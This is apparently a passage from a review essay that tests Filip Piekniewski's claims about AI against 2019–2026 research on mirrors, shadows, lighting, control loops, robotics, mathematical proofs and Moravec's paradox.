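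A system that finds a mirror must also interpret the reflection. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, tested ten vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 14,140 questions about scenes with reflections. The researchers marked the mirrors in advance. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 40.1% correctly, compared with 14.1% for guessing and 85.0% to 90.7% for people. On questions about where objects seen in a mirror really stood relative to one another, no model exceeded 22.3%, while people reached about 80%.

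The outlines made little difference. One smaller model scored 30.3% without them and 31.3% with them, so locating the mirror was not its main difficulty. Adding distance measurements lowered the same model's accuracy at judging collisions from 52.6% to 36.0%, because a depth camera pointed at a mirror gives misleading distances.

More capable models sometimes learn about themselves from a reflection. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and Lepri (2026) gave models control of a simulated body with a hidden feature that they could discover only in a mirror. It was mainly the stronger models that identified the feature and acted on it. Weaker ones often looked in the mirror without learning anything about themselves.

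### Shadows and lamps

In the second test, a program has to say which object casts which shadow. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) took up almost the same problem in *Instance Shadow Detection*. They outlined 3,623 pairs of objects and shadows in 1,000 photographs and trained a network, LISA, to find the pairs. Piekniewski had been willing to give the system the objects' locations, but LISA had to find them itself.

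Wang and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the shadow, the object and the two together each overlapped enough with the outlines people had drawn. When the required overlap (IoU) was 50%, LISA's average precision, which also penalises false pairs, was 50.9 out of 100. Averaged over that threshold and stricter ones, it was 21.6. LISA worked as a first attempt, but people still matched shadows to objects far more easily.

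Piekniewski chose these tasks because he thought that matching shadows and working out the lighting should help each other. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of LISA that estimates the direction of the light, its score fell from 21.6 to 20.1, a small difference but in the direction he expected.

In 2020 Piekniewski also suggested asking networks to spot inconsistent lighting, such as one shadow pointing the opposite way from the others. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Where Did the Light Come From?* They cut an object and its shadow out of a photograph and either put both back, put back only the object, or put both back mirrored so that the shadow contradicted the rest of the scene. The table shows accuracy in percent.

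| Task | Gemini-3.1-pro | GPT-5 | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the direction of a visible shadow (three choices) | 88.6 | 81.7 | 93.2 | 33.3 |
| Say where a missing shadow would fall (three choices) | 50.8 | 46.4 | 85.7 | 33.3 |
| Choose the picture with the correct shadow (two choices) | 63.0 | 54.1 | 90.9 | 50.0 |

So the models can detect the shadow but mostly cannot determine whether it belongs there. Asking them to reason step by step did not help, but they did better when an image generator drew the missing shadow and they read off its direction. Morita and colleagues conclude that image generators already contain the missing knowledge, because they are trained to produce plausible pictures. This result fits Piekniewski's view that a system learns more about light by reconstructing scenes than by naming them. But it counts against any claim that the system must watch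 scenes unfold in time, since the generator edits still pictures.

For the lamp test, Piekniewski wanted a program to infer from the pattern of shadows how many light sources there were, between one and about five. Wang and Sun (2026) come closest in *LAMP*, where they trained a vision-language model to list every lamp switched on in a room, including those outside the picture, and to rank them by how much light each contributes at a marked point.

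The answers for training came from a rendering program, which lit each virtual room with one lamp at a time. Because light adds up, the brightness at a point is the sum of the lamps' separate contributions, plus any background light. If lamp *k* contributes *C*ₖ, its share is

*r*ₖ = *C*ₖ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ),

and the lamp with the largest share is the dominant one. Before this training, the model never placed the dominant lamp within half a metre of its true position. Afterwards it did so 70.6% of the time in rendered rooms it had not seen.

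The initial 0% probably understates the model's ability, because it had to give exact coordinates in metres, which is much harder than counting. The final 70.6% also measures position, so it is not a measure of how often the model gets the number of lamps right. The model can also recognise a lamp by its appearance, whereas Piekniewski wanted the answer to be inferred from the shadows.

The method weakens one step in Piekniewski's argument, that people cannot label what they do not notice. A renderer can calculate which object casts which shadow, or how much light each lamp supplies, without anyone labelling it. Piekniewski had suggested rendered training pictures himself. But somebody still has to notice that the ability is missing and decide to render examples of it.

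### An axis of reflection

In 2020 he added a test in which a program must decide whether one part of a picture mirrors another across an axis. He was "pretty certain" that all the leading networks would "fail miserably", and planned to try it. This differs from visual chirality, in which a program decides whether someone has flipped a whole photograph left to right. Backwards writing can reveal that a photograph was flipped even if no part of it mirrors another.

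Piekniewski said low-level correlations could not solve his version. That seems wrong for an exact reflection, because a short program can fold the picture along each possible line and check whether the two sides match. The task becomes harder when ripples, objects in the way or a change of viewpoint spoil the match.

Networks trained for related tasks now exist. *CLIPSym* (2025) presents one that estimates the probability that each pixel lies on an axis of reflection symmetry, and that achieved the best results on three symmetry datasets. *Axis-level Symmetry Detection with Group-Equivariant Representation* (2025) describes one that predicts the midpoint, length and angle of each axis in complicated real scenes. These networks make a general failure of deep networks look unlikely. But a symmetrical object such as a vase has an axis even when the scene contains no reflection, so good results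 on symmetry do not directly settle his forecast.

### Specialists and a single system

Taken literally, Piekniewski's claim that nothing in computer vision could come close to these tasks was out of date within two years. Researchers collected and labelled pictures, then trained networks that performed usefully on mirrors and shadows. One would expect the field to respond to a new benchmark this way, but the response also illustrates his worry, because MirrorNet cannot match a shadow to its object and LISA cannot find a mirror.

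Piekniewski had said it would be better for a single system to solve all three tasks, and in 2020 he proposed training one network on all of them. A separate network can rely on any visual clue that works for its own task, but a shared one benefits more from representing the light and objects that produce mirror reflections, shadows and highlights. The specialised networks therefore count against his claim that the tasks were out of reach, but they don't meet his larger challenge of solving all three with one system.

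Vision-language models are single systems in the sense he wanted, because the same model can answer questions about mirrors, shadows and lamps. Their 2026 scores show that they still have weaknesses on the tests he proposed eight years earlier, though these are shrinking. On the mirror questions, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored nine points higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash, and it chose the right next movement 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the older model. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Morita and colleagues tested the strongest models available by December 2026. Neither group included a network trained by temporal prediction either, so Piekniewski's own remedy has not yet been tried on the tests he designed.

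## Language models, control loops and bodies, 2023 to 2026

By the spring of 2023, next-step prediction had become the most successful training method in AI, though with text instead of video. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a vast body of writing. In *Ai Reflections* that April, Piekniewski recognised this as the principle of his own Predictive Vision Model. He wrote that language models show "just how powerful that paradigm can be", but he thought language was the wrong thing to model. He called it an "abstracted shadow of reality" and still wanted to see the same method applied to raw sensor input.

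### What the shadow leaves out

Piekniewski complains that nothing in a language model's training objective refers to the world. The model learns which words are likely to come next, so it favours true statements only to the extent that people write them more often than false ones. Training also reduces average error, so supporting examples can outweigh a counterexample that would make a person abandon a theory.

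Text is an indirect record of reality, but that alone does not determine how much a model can learn from it. A CT scanner reconstructs the inside of a body from many flat projections, and a large library similarly describes falling objects from many angles. The things people never write down matter more. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots, gives the example of cleaning a greasy pan. Nobody posts instructions for moving the arm, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words.

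The company tested this on household tasks such as turning a sock inside out and using a key. Its own model had already trained on a wide range of robot behaviour. After further training on each task, usually with under nine hours of data, it succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model without the earlier robot training failed every task. Piekniewski was right, at least about manual skill, that text and captioned pictures leave out something essential.

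### Intelligence as nested control loops

The same month, in *The Atom of Intelligence*, Piekniewski proposed a replacement for text prediction. He starts with the first living cell, which needed two kinds of control. Internal control kept its chemistry running, and external control steered it towards nutrients and away from danger. Each depends on the other, because metabolism supplies the energy for behaviour, and behaviour has to bring that energy in. He calls this pair of control loops the "atom of intelligence".

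When cells joined into larger organisms, the pattern repeated, and some of the cells' interactions with the outside became part of the organism's internal control. Nerves later added loops fast enough for movement on top of the slower chemical ones. Piekniewski sees the same arrangement in groups of animals and in countries. He concludes that a brain does not divide neatly into components. For example, some people whose visual cortex no longer works can still respond to things they cannot consciously see, through an older structure called the superior colliculus.

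Piekniewski wants a theory of how to build large controllers out of small ones, comparable to the renormalization group, a method physicists use to relate a system's behaviour at different scales. As more control loops are joined, the whole must remain stable and be able to represent more complex dynamics. Engineers usually work in the opposite direction, designing a whole machine and then dividing it into parts.

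Stability is difficult because controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose a climate unit changes a room's temperature each minute by 1.2 times the gap between the target and the current temperature. With a target of 20°C and a room at 18°C, the temperature goes to 20.4, then 19.92, and settles. With a second identical unit in the room, the combined correction is 2.4 times the gap, and the temperature goes to 22.8, then 16.1, then 25.5, moving further from the target each time.

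Piekniewski states this problem without solving it. He regards the Predictive Vision Model as a start, but its units did not act on anything outside the network.

Piekniewski's theory also treats speech and writing as behaviour by which an animal tries to influence others, who are part of its environment like anything else. In his view, the meaning of a sentence is ultimately the reaction it was meant to produce and the one it does produce. He wants intelligence to be tested in the physical world, for example by whether a robot can make coffee in a random house.

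### Are prediction and control the same?

Piekniewski also claims that prediction and control are equivalent. A predictor, in his account, is a controller that keeps its forecast close to the incoming signal. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Let *ŝ* be an estimate of a signal *s*, let *T* be the temperature of a room with target *T\**, and let *k* be the share of the error removed at each step:

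*ŝ* ← *ŝ* + *k*·(*s* − *ŝ*)

*T* ← *T* + *k*·(*T\** − *T*)

If the signal and the target are both 20, both processes start at 10 and *k* is 0.5, then both produce 15, 17.5 and 18.75, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which series is the estimate and which is the room temperature.

Unlike the estimate, which is adjusted to match the world, the thermostat has to change the room to reach its target, so it also depends on how its equipment affects the room. It sends a command *u* = *g*·(*T\** − *T*), and the room changes by *b*·*u*, where *b* is the effect of the equipment, so *k* = *b*·*g*. If someone has connected an air conditioner instead of a heater, *b* is negative. With *k* at −0.5, each correction increases the error, and the room goes from 10 to 5 to −2.5.

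Watching a system without acting on it may not reveal *b*. Suppose each kilowatt of heating keeps a house 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, and a good thermostat holds it at 20. The heater uses 4 kilowatts when it is 0 degrees outside and 2 when it is 10. Someone studying the records could predict the indoor temperature perfectly but would find no connection between it and the heating. The records would also fit a house that stays at 20 by itself and has a useless heater. Switching the heater off would show whether it works.

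*Ai Reflections* opens with this distinction between correlation and causation. Piekniewski used it to criticize networks trained on labels and text, but it also applies to a network trained only on video. Film of a hand pushing a cup often shows what causes what, but a low prediction error does not guarantee that the network has learned the causal relationship.

### From watching to acting

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two in *V-JEPA 2*. Like its predecessor, their network first trained by filling in hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers acknowledge that its predictions at that stage "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions".

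They then froze the part that turns images into representations and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of film of a robot arm. People had steered the arm by remote control, and the recordings included its position in every frame. Given the present representation *z*, the arm's state *s* and an action *a*, the predictor *P* had to forecast the next representation. Training adjusted *P* to reduce

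‖*P*(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *z*_next‖₁.

To plan, the researchers kept *P* fixed, gave the robot a picture of the goal and searched for the actions that would reduce

‖*P*(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁.

To plan, the program samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best, and samples again around those. It then carries out only the first action before observing and planning again. The formulas for training and planning are almost identical, much as Piekniewski would expect. But training changes the predictor to match what happened, while planning changes the actions so that the predicted result matches what someone wants. Planning works only because the predictor has learned what actions do.

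The robots worked in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video. In three tests of reaching, the arm came within 4 centimetres of its goal. It also picked up and moved objects when the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. Video can therefore supply much of what a robot needs to know, and a comparatively small amount of experience with actions can make that knowledge usable. This is encouraging for Piekniewski's programme, but it also shows that his equation of prediction with control leaves out the robot's need for experience with actions.

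### "Exactly zero chance"

Piekniewski infers from the theory of control loops that there is "exactly zero chance" of an intelligent being emerging from a machine that predicts text. By intelligence he means the ability to control part of the outside world without being overwhelmed by its complexity. He also denies that we are near a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms everything. He argues that more computing power will not bring one about, just as a detailed simulation of nuclear fusion will not become a power plant.

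Yet he sees no fundamental reason why AI would be impossible on a digital computer, though he thinks it would be hugely inefficient. This concession weakens the fusion analogy. A simulated reactor produces no electricity, but a digital controller can move a real motor, and a computer can produce a real proof.

The evolutionary history also doesn't justify a probability of exactly zero, because it describes one way intelligence arose without ruling out others. If writing is behaviour that changes what other people do, as Piekniewski himself holds, a machine that only writes can still act on the world through its readers. The leading systems of 2026 are also no longer pure text predictors, since developers train them on whether their answers and actions succeed. His claim could therefore be true of a pure text predictor but have little bearing on systems built on one.

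### An insect brain by 2001

*Singularity missed* (Piekniewski, 2024), posted on 13 November, examines a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a $1,000 computer to match an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles over unfamiliar ground, find a particular kind of flower and return to its hive. A combat drone with that ability could find a target and return without help, but the drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled. Piekniewski concludes that Kurzweil was off by at least 23 years and that human-like intelligence should not be expected before the late 2040s. Even that date assumes that computers would match an insect brain in 2024, which he did not expect. The post was still the newest on his front page at the end of July 2026.

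The 2048 date seems to come from shifting Kurzweil's curve by 23 years. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) summarises his view that computing power was the only obstacle, and that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in about 20 years, or around 2025. Piekniewski's drone example is a fair objection to the idea that computing power is enough. But if computing power was not the obstacle, shifting its curve to a later date does not produce a sound forecast either.

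Moravec's paradox also counts against the calculation, because it implies that machines need not acquire abilities in the order animals did, from insect to mouse to human. So the lack of a mechanical bee is weak evidence about when a machine will do advanced mathematics.

### Proofs, long tasks and unfamiliar rules

A proof in November 2026 clearly broke that order. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This matters for Piekniewski's complaint about averages, because Lean rejects a proof with one wrong step, however many other steps are correct. People may not understand how the model found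 the argument, but the proof cannot reach its conclusion through faulty reasoning.

Models have also improved at longer practical tasks. In 2023 Piekniewski reported that GPT models had failed almost all the programming questions he gave them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how many hours of skilled human work are in the tasks a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour on METR's tasks, which were mostly software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a figure of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

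ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Piekniewski's idea of intelligence as coping with changing rules. It tests whether a system can discover the rules of small game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These environments lack the friction, noise and clutter of a kitchen, but the result shows more than skill at one game with known rules.

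All of this is consistent with Piekniewski's definition, which requires control of the physical world, but it shows how much a system can do without meeting that definition.

### Coffee and other people's houses

The coffee test predates Piekniewski's essay. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, traces it to 2007, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that robots would never make a cup of coffee, though a person could make one even with an unfamiliar machine.

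*Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that made a hot drink in a laboratory after someone told it they were tired and wanted one. GPT-4, a language model, divided the job into steps and adapted program code from a library of movements such as scooping, pouring and opening drawers. Feedback loops updated the gripper's position 40 times a second, so the arm could follow a cup that someone moved. GPT-4 planned the task, while the control loops and prepared movements provided most of the physical skill. The system recognised a white cup about 90% of the time when 20 to 30% of it was hidden, but about 20% of the time when 80 to 90% was hidden.

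Working in unfamiliar houses is a separate challenge for robots. In September 2026 Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026). A version without earlier training on Figure's large collection of human behaviour had a success rate of 9%, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

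*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese news service Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), describes the rules. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, which for the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The homes and objects were new, but the robots had trained on the same three chores elsewhere. Figure also started this model from random parameters and trained it on recordings of behaviour, whereas the previous version had started from a vision-language model. The jump from 9% to 56% therefore did not come from building on a model trained on text, which fits Piekniewski's view of what robots should learn from.

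So robots have made coffee in a prepared setting, and they have succeeded at other chores in strangers' homes a little more than half the time. To make coffee in a random house, a robot would have to handle both the task and an unfamiliar home. Commercial use still needs preparation too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that general models substantially reduce the data needed for a new task, but the company's customers still upload their own data and adapt the model to each application.

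### Driverless cars

In *Ai Reflections*, Piekniewski called self-driving cars "nothing but a very limited, geofenced demo", meaning they worked only inside a mapped boundary. For years he had tracked how often test cars left autonomous mode, using companies' reports to California, while warning that the companies could manipulate these figures.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the publication AI as Normal Technology, states that self-driving cars and trucks are already on the roads and are "already much safer than human drivers", but it gives no crash rates. A proper comparison would need human drivers on the same streets in the same weather, and a good record within a limited area does not show that a car can drive anywhere. Still, a service that carries passengers without a driver is more than a demonstration. If it also has fewer serious crashes than people do, Piekniewski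 can no longer argue that rare disasters make the technology unfit for the road. His case for forecasting could survive, because engineers can build forecasts of other road users' behavior into the car.

### Does the paradox still hold?

The same essay argues that Moravec's paradox was never a tested law. Researchers give little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. If there were 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, the correlation between human and machine difficulty would be 0. Without the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, it would be −1.

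This is a strong objection to using the paradox to predict which abilities machines will acquire next, but it does not undermine Moravec's original observation. The gap he saw was real regardless of how researchers chose their examples. A weaker form of it remains when a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis but a robot fails to tidy up or make the bed in nearly half its attempts.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also doubts the evolutionary explanation. It suggests that reasoning is easy for machines only in closed domains, and that AI improves where it can get immediate, accurate feedback on its answers. Its statement that AI has not yet solved open-ended scientific research looks dated after the proofs of 2026, but its explanation fits the proofs well, because a proof checker provides this kind of feedback. Physical Intelligence similarly attributes the paradox to a shortage of data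 on physical behaviour. Results from Figure and Physical Intelligence support this, since in both cases more experience of behaviour made a large difference with little or no change in the tasks.

The gap should close slowly if robots need the equivalent of a billion years of evolution, but it could close quickly if they mainly need recordings and practice. Benjie Holson, who designed the household challenges, told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest ones to take a year or more. Robots completed almost all of them in about three months. However, public demonstrations can exaggerate this progress. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, a company that makes cameras for robots, told TechCentral.ie that most humanoids on show are remotely controlled or follow very specific routines.

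### How much a system can do without hands

Weak physical skill limits a disembodied system less than Piekniewski's argument requires. Mathematics and software development require no physical skill, and much of the work of improving AI is software development. A system that can write can also ask people to run an experiment or build a machine, and it can direct a robot, as GPT-4 did in the coffee experiment. Physical tasks still need Piekniewski's control loops, but a human assistant or a robot's motor controller can provide them.

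Physical processes still limit the speed of some kinds of progress. A system cannot deduce a new drug's effect from existing medical knowledge if nobody has made the necessary observations, and faster reasoning does not speed up a clinical trial. Building new chips and power stations also takes physical work. These limits are reasons to expect delays in any rapid growth of machine intelligence, though better robots would shorten some of these delays.
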